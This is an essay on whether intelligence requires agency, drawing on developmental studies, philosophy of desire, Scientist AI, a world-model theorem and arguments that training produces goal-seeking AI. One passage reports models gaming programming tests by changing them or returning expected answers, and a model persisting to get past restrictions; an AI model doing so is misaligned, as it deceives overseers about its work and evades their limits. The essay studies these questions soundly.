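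People show a similar gap. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults four objects and a machine that switched on when the right ones were placed on it. In the harder version, it switched on only when all the right objects were on it together. One group chose their own tests, another watched a recording of somebody else's, and a third proposed tests but saw the outcomes of another person's.

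| Group | Identified exactly the right objects (harder version) |
|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% |
| Watched someone else's tests | 45% |
| Proposed tests but saw someone else's outcomes | 12% |

Guessing yes or no for each object would succeed about 6% of the time. The watchers did far better, so they learned a good deal without acting, though less than the people whose tests they saw. Samiei and colleagues think tests help most when they address the possibilities the learner is considering. The third group's result fits this, although outcomes that did not come from their own tests may also have misled them.

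They gave the same task to six language models from 2025 and concluded that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. In the harder version, 34 of 51 people found both the objects and the rule. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials, while DeepSeek's chat model succeeded once. GPT-5's success does not show what passive learning can achieve, because its training included reinforcement learning.

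### Growing up with very little movement

If bodily action were necessary to become intelligent, children who have hardly been able to move since infancy should have great difficulty reasoning. Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles. In type 1, the most severe common form, symptoms begin in the first six months, and without treatment children never sit unaided. *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reports on 22 of these children, aged 3 to 11, who took a version of Raven's matrices. The examiner pointed to each answer in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, sometimes with only the eyes or eyebrows. Their median IQ was 120, and the more severely affected children did as well as the others.

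The sample was selective, since it included only children who could reliably signal yes or no and had complete records, and the IQ scores came from one kind of puzzle. Other results are mixed. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, reviewed nine studies. Three found normal performance, three found above-average performance in some respects, and three found impairment. In one of the nine, two-year-olds with the milder type 2, who cannot walk, watched a researcher hide a toy under one of three cups and turn the table around. They did as well as healthy children at finding the toy. The studies that found impairment included more children with type 1.

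In *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026), 14 of 32 treated toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 scored below the normal range for cognition. Their scores correlated with how well they used their hands (0.65), but not clearly with their overall motor function. Handling objects may help children learn to think, but tests for toddlers often involve handling objects, so weak hands could also lower the scores directly. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* notes that the protein deficiency behind the disease may also affect the brain. As with the village survey, several causes could explain the correlation.

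Other evidence suggests that movement helps. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes seven infants with spina bifida who improved markedly on three tasks, including following an adult's pointing, after they learned to crawl at an average age of 19.6 months. They were also older by then, which could explain part of the improvement. Movement can also help indirectly, because some of what children learn through walking comes from other people. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, infants who walk are more likely than crawlers to bring objects to their mothers, and better motor skills change how adults interact with them.

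*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) reports that people born without hands generally understand other people's hand actions as well as anyone, though one study found that they had weaker short-term memory for these actions. This is good evidence that understanding an action does not require being able to imitate it. Ostarek and Bottini warn that it does not show that people can understand an action without any experience, since people born without hands have often seen hands at work.

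All of these people have agency. A child who can move only their eyes still chooses where to look, wants things, and can get them by answering yes or no. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that intelligence requires a lot of bodily movement, but does little to show whether it requires any action at all. Machines are a better test of that, because it would be unethical to deprive a child of every way of affecting anything.

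### The argument from relevance

Even a learner with unlimited records has to work out what in them matters. The enactive school in cognitive science, which treats thinking as part of how living things sustain themselves, holds that this requires having something at stake. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman have defended a related argument about the limits of AI. In outline:

1. Every situation has countless features, and an intelligent being must pick out the few that matter.
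2. Things matter only to a being that can be better or worse off.
3. Only a being that must keep itself in existence can be better or worse off in its own right.
4. So only such a being can be intelligent.

Drawing on Jaeger's work, López-Díaz and Gershenson contrast a hammer, whose purpose comes from its user, with an organism, whose parts serve to maintain the whole. They also distinguish systems confined to rules set by someone else from systems that can rebuild the constraints they work under. Under the rules of chess, a piece's position matters and its colour scheme doesn't, but outside games nobody supplies a complete list of what matters.

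Chess and ordinary life do differ in this way, but the argument treats having things matter to oneself and recognising what matters as the same ability. A vet can tell which of a cat's symptoms are serious without being any worse off if the cat is ill. A bacterium's life is at stake, but it can recognise very few of the things that threaten it. A language model might similarly learn from text that a gas leak matters more than a dusty shelf. Defenders of the argument could answer that the model has copied this judgement from people and would fail in situations nobody has written about. Researchers could test that prediction, but the three premises do not establish it.

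Ma and Narayanan reply instead that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal in a changing environment, so a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could require as much intelligence. This answers the view that survival matters because it is hard, but not the enactive school's concern, which is whether the goal belongs to the system itself.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding, which is whatever connects symbols to things outside them, but not embodiment, which is presence in the physical world. Someone who knows no Hungarian and has only a Hungarian dictionary lacks grounding, because looking up a word leads only to more Hungarian words. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that must earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It could sell code fixes, compare which work pays best, and ask a human helper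 to transfer money or get past checks for bots. It would have no body, but its successes and failures would connect its words to something real.

The example is good evidence that intelligence does not require a body. But this model is very active, and three of the four properties Ma and Narayanan use to define intelligence already involve acting or being driven to act.

| Property | What it involves | Is agency built in? |
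|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Ranking states and being driven towards better ones | Yes |
| Prediction | Anticipating a signal | No |
| Understanding causes | Learning which of one's own actions change the environment | Yes |
| Learning from experience | Changing oneself in pursuit of a goal | Yes |

By this standard, someone who learned from a report that walking cheers people up would not have learned about causes in the required way. The definition therefore assumes what the learning claim is supposed to show. Ma and Narayanan also argue only that the four properties are sufficient for intelligence, so something might be intelligent without having all of them. They support their list by showing that it satisfies five existing definitions. One of these is Chollet's, which requires only efficient learning, so they have to read motivation into it.

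One of their examples, AlphaFold, also supports the opposite view. They list it among systems that learned by trial and error in a digital environment, but it learned mainly from known protein structures. Its success is evidence that a system can learn a lot from other people's experiments.

### What still requires action

The claim that intelligence can be acquired only by acting is probably false of individual learners. The language model Chinchilla had learned only from text, yet it could experiment successfully after seeing a few examples with explanations. Someone could keep the claim by denying that this took any intelligence, but they would need a reason other than how Chinchilla was trained.

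Acting may still be the most efficient way to learn many things. A learner that acts can test its own mistakes, but a passive learner needs records that happen to cover them or a teacher to explain them. This could matter a great deal in practice, because nobody has written explanations for most of what a child learns by playing with a spoon.

Discovering something new sometimes requires action too, but not always. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has measured, because the protein follows patterns found in others. But if existing records fit two explanations equally well, somebody has to intervene to find out which is right. A system that had only read could work out which experiment was needed and ask a person to run it.

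## Intelligence without agency, and agency without intelligence

Anyone who holds the definitional claim can dismiss a real counterexample by denying that it is intelligent. Philosophers can avoid this objection by imagining a being and stipulating that it thinks.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, beings rooted to the ground who take a great interest in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, and one might spend a morning hoping the clouds will clear. But they cannot move or communicate, and they have no disposition to do either. They differ in this from paralysed people, who are still disposed to act. Milligan (2007) notes in *Whimsical Desires* that this is partly why paralysis is frustrating.

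Strawson was arguing against the theory that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this as the most widely held theory of desire. Weather Watchers are not disposed to do anything, so on this theory they cannot want the clouds to clear. Strawson thinks they can, because they would be pleased if the clouds cleared and displeased if they didn't.

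The definitional claim says that intelligence involves both having goals and acting on them. An intelligent Weather Watcher would be a counterexample whether Strawson or the usual theory is right. On Strawson's view it has goals, at least in the sense of things it wants, but never acts on them, and on the usual theory it has no goals.

Strawson argues that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. On this view, a Weather Watcher doesn't have a disposition to act just because it would act if it grew arms and learned to control the clouds. Milligan gives the example of a pile of the chemicals in a human body. The pile would applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde* if somebody first organised it into an opera lover, but that doesn't give it a disposition to applaud.

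A more serious objection is that thinking is itself something we do. Milligan explains that by "action" Strawson means overt, public behaviour, which leaves out mental arithmetic. Suppose a Weather Watcher wants to know whether the rainy season is getting longer, so it deliberately recalls each of the last ten years and counts the wet days. It is taking steps towards a goal, so if agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, this Weather Watcher is an agent even though it has no overt behaviour.

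In later work, Strawson argued that we control much less of our thinking than we suppose. We can set our minds to a problem, but then the thoughts just arrive. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since setting one's mind to a problem is still doing something. We still say that darts players hit the bullseye, even though they control only the throw.

A better counterexample would be a creature that never even sets its mind to anything. Neil Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* comes closer with the "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have also lost the ability to feel pleasure and displeasure. They still hold standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. Roughley thinks this is enough for wanting, which at its core is an attitude one could express as "Let it be the case that the clouds clear". He adds that wanting requires beliefs, but that something could arguably have beliefs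 without wanting anything. The last row of the table describes such a creature.

| Being | Has beliefs | Wants things | Feels pleasure | Is disposed to move | Thinks on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weather Watcher | Yes | Yes, for Strawson | Yes | No | Probably |
| Disaffected Weather Watcher | Yes | Yes, for Roughley | No | No | Probably |
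| Pure believer | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The pure believer might still reason well. Correct conclusions about the weather would usually occur to it the way the answer to a crossword clue occurs to someone in the shower. People do give credit for such answers. But the person in the shower had usually tried to solve the clue earlier, and the pure believer has never tried to do anything, so it is less clear that it deserves the same credit.

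These stories show at most that the word "intelligent" doesn't rule out a thinker that doesn't act. A defender of the definitional claim can say that the pure believer only seems possible because the description is so short, much as a map that needs five colours seems possible until someone tries to draw it. The Weather Watchers also don't help anyone measure intelligence, because explorers who landed on their planet could easily mistake them for plants.

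### AlphaFold and the model that only answers

AlphaFold is a real system that is not an agent on any of the usual accounts, but it is doubtful whether it is intelligent. Like a pocket calculator, it does one thing, and by Chollet's definition a trained system that cannot acquire another skill is not intelligent.

One can also doubt that a system without experiences is intelligent, a doubt that does not arise for the Weather Watchers, who have them. Strawson describes a machine, with no electronics, that sorts round shapes from square ones using a round hole and a square hole. We call this ability mental in people, but few of us would call it mental in the machine. Strawson proposes that only beings with experiences have mental properties, and admits to "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". Someone who shares the intuition could accept that the Weather Watchers are intelligent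 and deny that AlphaFold is, without appealing to goals.

A language model that only answers questions is a much better candidate for intelligence, because it can explain a poem, find a bug in a program and plan a lesson. But it less clearly lacks agency, since it may count as an agent under the intentional stance.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from rewards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this implies that a creature could have desires even if it could neither move nor feel. Reinforcement learning gives a language model something similar, but the software that computes the reward is usually separate from the model, and the learning usually stops before anyone uses the model. Schroeder's theory therefore doesn't clearly settle whether a finished chatbot has desires.

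The ideal test case would be a system that has a chatbot's broad capabilities but, like AlphaFold, doesn't try to bring about any particular result. Two proposals describe systems like this, though their purpose is to make AI safe, not to define intelligence.

### Services with limits

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could be a collection of services rather than a single agent with plans for the world. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stop. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could become more capable without any part of it having a long-term goal.

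For example, a town council that wants a bridge could ask one service to produce twenty designs, another to estimate their costs and a third to look for faults. The council would then choose a design. Every service might be better at its task than any human engineer, but none of them would be trying to get a bridge built.

Drexler's proposal is a plausible way to organise intelligent work, but it is not a clear example of intelligence without agency. Drexler allowed that a service could pursue a goal within its limits, and a service that spends an hour searching for faults may be an agent during that hour. The council is also an agent, and it decides what the designs are for. The proposal is better evidence that a highly intelligent system need not have large or permanent goals.

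### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues want to remove goals more thoroughly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

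A gardener might ask such a system whether watering some wilting tomato plants will save them. With invented numbers and only two theories, the calculation would go like this:

| Theory | Probability at first | Chance that only one corner of the bed wilts | Probability after seeing that | Chance of recovery if watered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soil is too dry | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The roots have a fungus | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

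1. The system multiplies each theory's first probability by how well it predicts the observation, which gives 0.06 for dry soil and 0.24 for fungus.
2. It divides both numbers by their total, 0.30, so that they add up to 1. Dry soil now has a probability of 0.2 and fungus 0.8.
3. It answers the question by weighting each theory's prediction: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The plants have a 26% chance of recovering. A chatbot trained on people's rankings might give a more hopeful answer, because gardeners like good news. The Scientist AI is supposed to answer 26% regardless of what people want to hear.

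*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. The agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people set. The goal of avoiding harm would then belong to the people who chose the limit.

One objection to the whole design is that choosing what to compute already requires goals. A real system could not consider every possible theory about tomatoes, so it would have to decide which theories to develop, which observations to examine and when to stop. To decide well, it would need some idea of what is worth finding out.

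A defender of the design can reply that all of these decisions serve one fixed standard, accuracy. Given the data and the starting probabilities, the correct answer is 26%, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the gardener. A satellite navigation program also decides which side roads to examine, without wanting to reach the destination.

I find much of this reply convincing for exact calculations, but real systems would have to approximate. If the errors were random, they would only be a nuisance. But if the system regularly erred in whichever direction brought the gardener back with more questions, an observer could predict its answers better by assuming it wanted the gardener to keep asking.

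Another difficulty is that forecasts can affect what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicts that the bank is safe, the bank may survive. Either forecast could then turn out to be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should make, and a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts. Designers can avoid this by asking the system what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

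In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the approach. If LawZero produces a system that explains new observations better than human scientists do, people who hold the definitional claim will have to say that the system is not intelligent or find a goal in it. If they say its goal is to give correct answers, then a calculator has that goal too, and the definitional claim no longer explains what calculators lack.

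### Floridi's agents without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Luciano Floridi (2023) argues that language models do not think, reason or understand, because they work on the formal structure of texts and not on their meaning. Yet they succeed at tasks such as summarising *The Divine Comedy*, which people need understanding to do. Floridi concludes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence".

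Unintelligent agents cast doubt on the testing claim, though they are not evidence against the definitional claim. If a system can act successfully without any intelligence, counting its successes may not measure intelligence at all.

Floridi's definition of agency is fairly undemanding. In a 2004 paper with Jeff Sanders, he counted anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and said that a man does not differ from an earthquake in this respect. The 2023 article distinguishes AI from a sea wave, which also changes its surroundings but can't learn to do so better. This is an improvement, but Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn. By that definition, Floridi would be describing a system with some intelligence and calling it unintelligent.

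Part of Floridi's evidence is out of date. In January 2023 ChatGPT could not work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Two and a half years later, language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the argument that models understand nothing must now rest mainly on how they work. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a later notice for a lecture by Floridi, restates the thesis on that basis, describing AI systems as solving problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Denying them intention raises a problem for the thesis, however, because on the standard philosophical theory of action a system with no intentions is not an agent either.

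### Van Lier's reply

Maud van Lier objects to both halves of Floridi's description. The intelligence that van Lier wants to keep turns out to be the user's. The argument runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT produces a meaningful text only if someone gives it a suitable prompt and corrects the result.
2. So the user and the model produce the text together, and the agent is the pair.
3. The user understands what makes a text meaningful.
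4. So the agent that produces the text is not free of intelligence.

Van Lier takes the idea of a collaborative agent from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applies it to automated cars and weapons that work under human supervision. The idea suited the ChatGPT of 2023 reasonably well, but it suits a coding agent less well because the user may type one sentence and come back an hour later to a working program. Even in 2023, the second step was doubtful. A customer who orders soup and sends it back for more salt contributes to the soup, but we don't usually credit the customer with the cook's skill.

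Van Lier also thinks that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to be useful. If earthquakes are agents, "agent" means little more than "cause". Van Lier prefers the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". A hungry animal has to eat, but it is up to the animal when to eat, which way to go and how fast to chew. On van Lier's account, agents follow stable patterns that depend on their kind, history and surroundings, but they can always depart from these patterns. Van Lier calls this "indeterminate determinability", a phrase borrowed from Edmund Husserl.

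It is unclear whether a language model qualifies. Its probabilities give it stable patterns, and the random draw of the next word allows departures from them. But randomness isn't enough, since connecting a thermostat to a pair of dice would not let it choose the temperature. Van Lier leaves open whether training counts as a personal history and whether a model can choose not to respond. Van Lier is also undecided about whether "self-driving laboratories", in which AI generates hypotheses and uses a robot to test them, are autonomous or are doing more elaborate automated work.

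| Question | Floridi | Van Lier | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model understand its texts? | No | No | None |
| Is the model an agent? | Yes, because it acts successfully and learns | Undecided, because things would have to be up to it | Mostly about the word "agent" |
| Is the agent free of intelligence? | Yes, the model is | No, because the agent includes the user | Mostly about what to count as the agent |
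| Does the model's success depend on an intelligent user? | Much less than van Lier thinks | Yes, at present | About the facts |

Most of the dispute would disappear if Floridi and van Lier used "system that changes things and learns" for one idea and "system that things are up to" for the other. They would still disagree about the last row, which researchers can investigate by gradually giving models less help and measuring how much the results worsen. Both also assume that the models understand nothing, which is at least as open to question as anything they disagree about.

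### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reliably reaches a wide enough variety of multi-step goals, the information needed to predict its environment must be present in its behaviour. For such agents, this rules out a proposal the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without learning any internal model of its surroundings.

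They make these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- Its choice of action depends only on what has happened so far and on the goal that it has been given, with no randomness.
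- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent succeeds at least 60% of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Imagine a robot that picks up wet cups and succeeds 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then succeed in more than five of its next ten attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed in five or fewer, without dropping cups on purpose. A capable robot presses red. The researcher repeats the offer with six in place of five, and the robot still presses red. With seven, it switches to blue. The researcher can infer from the switch that the robot's chance of picking up a cup is about 70%, even if nothing inside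 the robot looks like a record of that number.

By asking enough questions of this kind, one can estimate the probability P of every possible result of every action. The theorem limits how wrong each estimate can be:

**error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))**

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Shortfall from the best agent (δ) | Largest possible error when P is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
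| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The first row tells us nothing, because no estimate of a 50% chance can be wrong by more than 0.5. But the guarantee improves as the goals get longer. The agent in the last row has only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet it must encode a model as accurate as that of a perfect agent whose goals have up to 51 steps. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. With 51 steps and no shortfall, the estimate of a 1% chance could be anything from zero to about 3%, so even a very good agent may know little about unusual accidents.

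Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents that optimize only for the next moment do not need a model. If an agent always picks the key most likely to open a door, its choice shows which key is best, but not whether that key works nine times in ten or one time in fifty. This may be why a thermostat can do its job with so little information about the house.

Real agents are less consistent than the theorem requires, so Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The assumption that the agent sees everything is also unrealistic; a card player, for example, sees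 only their own hand. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information for a model.

The theorem limits Floridi's claim that AI can act successfully without the need to "grasp anything". If success means reaching varied goals over many steps, the system must at least carry detailed information about how its environment works. People who think intelligence is mainly the ability to predict will call such a system intelligent.

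Floridi can reply that carrying information is not the same as understanding it. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Legg and Hutter's impossibly large table of good responses would satisfy the theorem, even though it only looks up entries. The required knowledge is also shallow in one respect, because a greenhouse robot could keep humidity and mould at whatever levels its owner wants without encoding which causes the other. It might then fail when the owner starts using a fungicide that breaks the link between them.

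The theorem implies that a competent agent must contain a world model, but not that anything with a world model is an agent, so it is no objection to Scientist AI. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them to make those agents safer. An extracted model could predict what would happen if someone took a given action, without any preference about what anyone does. But they also point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal, so turning such a model into an agent would mostly require adding a goal and a planning program.

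## Whether greater intelligence tends to bring agency

If an accurate world model needs only a goal and a planning program to become an agent, whether greater intelligence tends to bring agency depends on how often capable systems acquire both. Training might produce them unintentionally, so builders who wanted a system that only answers questions could end up with an agent. Or people might add them on purpose because agents are more useful, though they could also decide not to. Either would make the tendency real, but showing that it happens would take different evidence in each case.

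### Training systems to get past obstacles

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training can turn capable systems into agents. They use "want" to describe behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it feels anything. Their argument is roughly this:

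1. Difficult tasks require plans that survive unexpected obstacles.
2. Training that rewards success at such tasks favours systems that can plan in this way.
3. A system that keeps steering around obstacles towards an outcome is pursuing a goal.
4. So training systems to do difficult tasks tends to produce systems that pursue goals.

*The Road to Wanting*, also from the supplement, compares a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. If a road is closed, only the driver who knows the map can find another way. The supplement also describes a digger wasp that leaves a cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it inspects the inside. Each time the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. It did this forty times in a row. A wasp from another colony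 skipped the inspection after two or three rounds, which looks more like trying to get the cricket inside. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution favoured small improvements of this kind, and that training does too.

The argument is plausible for long tasks in a changing environment. A complete plan for a year of laboratory work would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, so a researcher has to keep replanning. The argument is less plausible for AlphaFold, which can solve a very difficult problem without anything unexpected happening along the way.

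The range of obstacles a system responds to also matters. The chess engine Stockfish can find a way to win against almost anything its opponent does on the board, but if the opponent tips the board over, Stockfish does nothing. Chess engines have become much stronger since Deep Blue without starting to pursue anything outside the game. A system can therefore be very persistent within a task without responding to anything outside it, including someone switching it off.

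Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, has objected that a system can help someone achieve a long-term goal without wanting it. Suppose the organiser of a music festival asks a system every morning what to do next and follows its advice. When the main band cancels, the system suggests a replacement, and when the field floods, it finds another. But if the organiser asks one morning how to get the festival cancelled, the system answers equally well. The organiser and the system together steer towards a successful festival, so the pair meets Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of wanting one. The system alone doesn't, because its aim changes with the question.

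Some models appear to pursue results that nobody asked for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the supplement, cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or changing the tests instead of solving the problem. The model may have had the goal of passing tests, or only a habit that training had rewarded. One way to tell would be to block the usual tricks and see whether it invents others. OpenAI describes a model that often kept looking for a way past a restriction where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. This is better evidence of a goal, because a fixed habit is unlikely to work against a new restriction.

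Yudkowsky and Soares add that the goal may differ from whatever the training rewarded. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* notes that evolution selected humans for having descendants, partly by giving them a desire for hot meals. That desire served evolution's target well enough until humans were clever enough to invent birth control. If AI training works similarly, the festival organiser's control over the system's aim may not last. But a system can learn to plan around obstacles even if this further claim is false.

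### Prediction and the choice of goal

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting and steering. They say in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that they have no problem with other definitions in other contexts. Their definition makes better steering part of greater intelligence, so the interesting question is whether a system that gets better at predicting will also start to steer.

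They argue that greater intelligence will bring agency, because making good predictions takes work. A physicist who wants to predict how a new material behaves may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. But as with Scientist AI, these choices can be made only to improve accuracy, and someone else can run the experiment. The argument shows that a very good predictor probably needs to manage its own work, but not that it needs plans for the world.

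Accuracy also differs from other goals because it has a single standard. Suppose it rains on 80% of days that begin with a certain kind of sky. The table compares two ways of scoring a forecaster, by the probability they assigned to what happened and by the natural logarithm of that probability.

| Stated chance of rain | Average score using the probability | Average score using its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
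| 60% | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 100% | 0.80 | Minus infinity |

The simple score rewards the forecaster for exaggerating, whereas the logarithmic score is highest for the honest answer. Developers train language models with the logarithmic score. Two forecasters with the same information will therefore tend to agree more as they improve. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that accuracy converges in this way but steering toward outcomes does not. Two generals on opposite sides of a war will not agree more as they become more skilled, because they are trying to bring about different things.

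The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related claim in 2012, the orthogonality thesis. It says that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple agent to represent. The thesis implies that a brilliant agent could have the final goal of counting blades of grass, but not that such an agent is likely.

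Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have. It doesn't show that intelligent systems will have goals, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Someone can accept the thesis whether they think that every intelligent being must have some goal or that an intelligent being could have none.

### The argument from exploitation

An older argument is that capable systems will act as if they had goals, whatever those goals are. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10p to swap any drink for one they prefer.

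| Drink in hand | Swap offered | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Cocoa | 10p |
| Cocoa | Coffee | 20p |
| Coffee | Tea | 30p |

They end up with the tea they started with and 30p less. Economists call this a money pump, since the seller can repeat the trades until the buyer's money runs out.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, it acts as if it assigned a number, or utility, to each outcome and always chose the option with the highest average utility. For example, if its utilities are 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for cocoa, it will give up a guaranteed coffee for a gamble between tea and cocoa whenever the chance of tea is above 60%. One of the conditions rules out circles like the one above. Another, completeness, requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between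 them.

The argument from exploitation, usually called the coherence argument, then goes like this:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, others can exploit the agent.
2. Very capable systems will not leave themselves open to exploitation.
3. So some utility function will fit the choices of very capable systems.
4. So very capable systems will pursue goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that the last step doesn't follow, because any behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that this is because a utility function can rank whatever happened above every other possible history. If the drinker's utility is 1 for swapping tea for cocoa, then coffee, then tea while losing 30p, and 0 for everything else, the drinker made no mistake. A utility function like this would also fit a leaf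 blowing around a car park. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness ran into a similar problem when the goals could concern a system's own outputs.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Yudkowsky has responded that a system graded on results will lose marks for going round in circles, so training will remove that behaviour even though some strange utility function would fit it. This is a good reply, but it depends on the grading rather than the theorem, so it is really the planning argument again. The theorem couldn't have replaced the grading anyway, since Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe it as applying to "any entity pursuing some outcomes over others", which already has something like a goal.

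Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but defends the claim that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a pressure would be enough to support the claim that greater intelligence tends to bring agency. Experiments are needed to find out how strong the pressure is and whether anything opposes it.

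The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the argument's starting point, because no theorem proves that an agent must either fit a utility function or be open to exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on further assumptions, and Thornley thinks at least one of these is doubtful.

In Thornley's example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Their preferences have a gap, because someone exactly indifferent between the two would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. This gap violates the completeness condition, so no utility function can represent their preferences.

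A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering to swap the egg for the album, and then charging a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Someone who accepted both offers would have paid a dollar to get their own egg back. They can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. They could have kept the egg for free, so they keep the album rather than pay to get the egg back. Following this rule never requires them to act against their preferences, because they didn't prefer the egg with the fee to the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects against every money pump of this kind, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming and its preferences aren't circular.

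If Thornley is right, a very capable system could have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. But someone with such gaps can still want things and make plans to get them. Thornley's objection therefore undermines the claim that capable agents must maximise a utility function, but leaves open whether capable systems tend to become agents. The case that training brings agency still rests mostly on the planning argument.

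### Why people turn tools into agents

People may build agents deliberately even if training never produces one by accident. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, rather than as an agent. Such a tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and reports it to a person, while an agent would also take that action.

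Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of them economic. Suppose a program takes a minute to prepare an order and a person takes another minute to approve it. Making the program infinitely fast only cuts the total from two minutes to one, so as programs get faster, the person causes a larger share of the delay.

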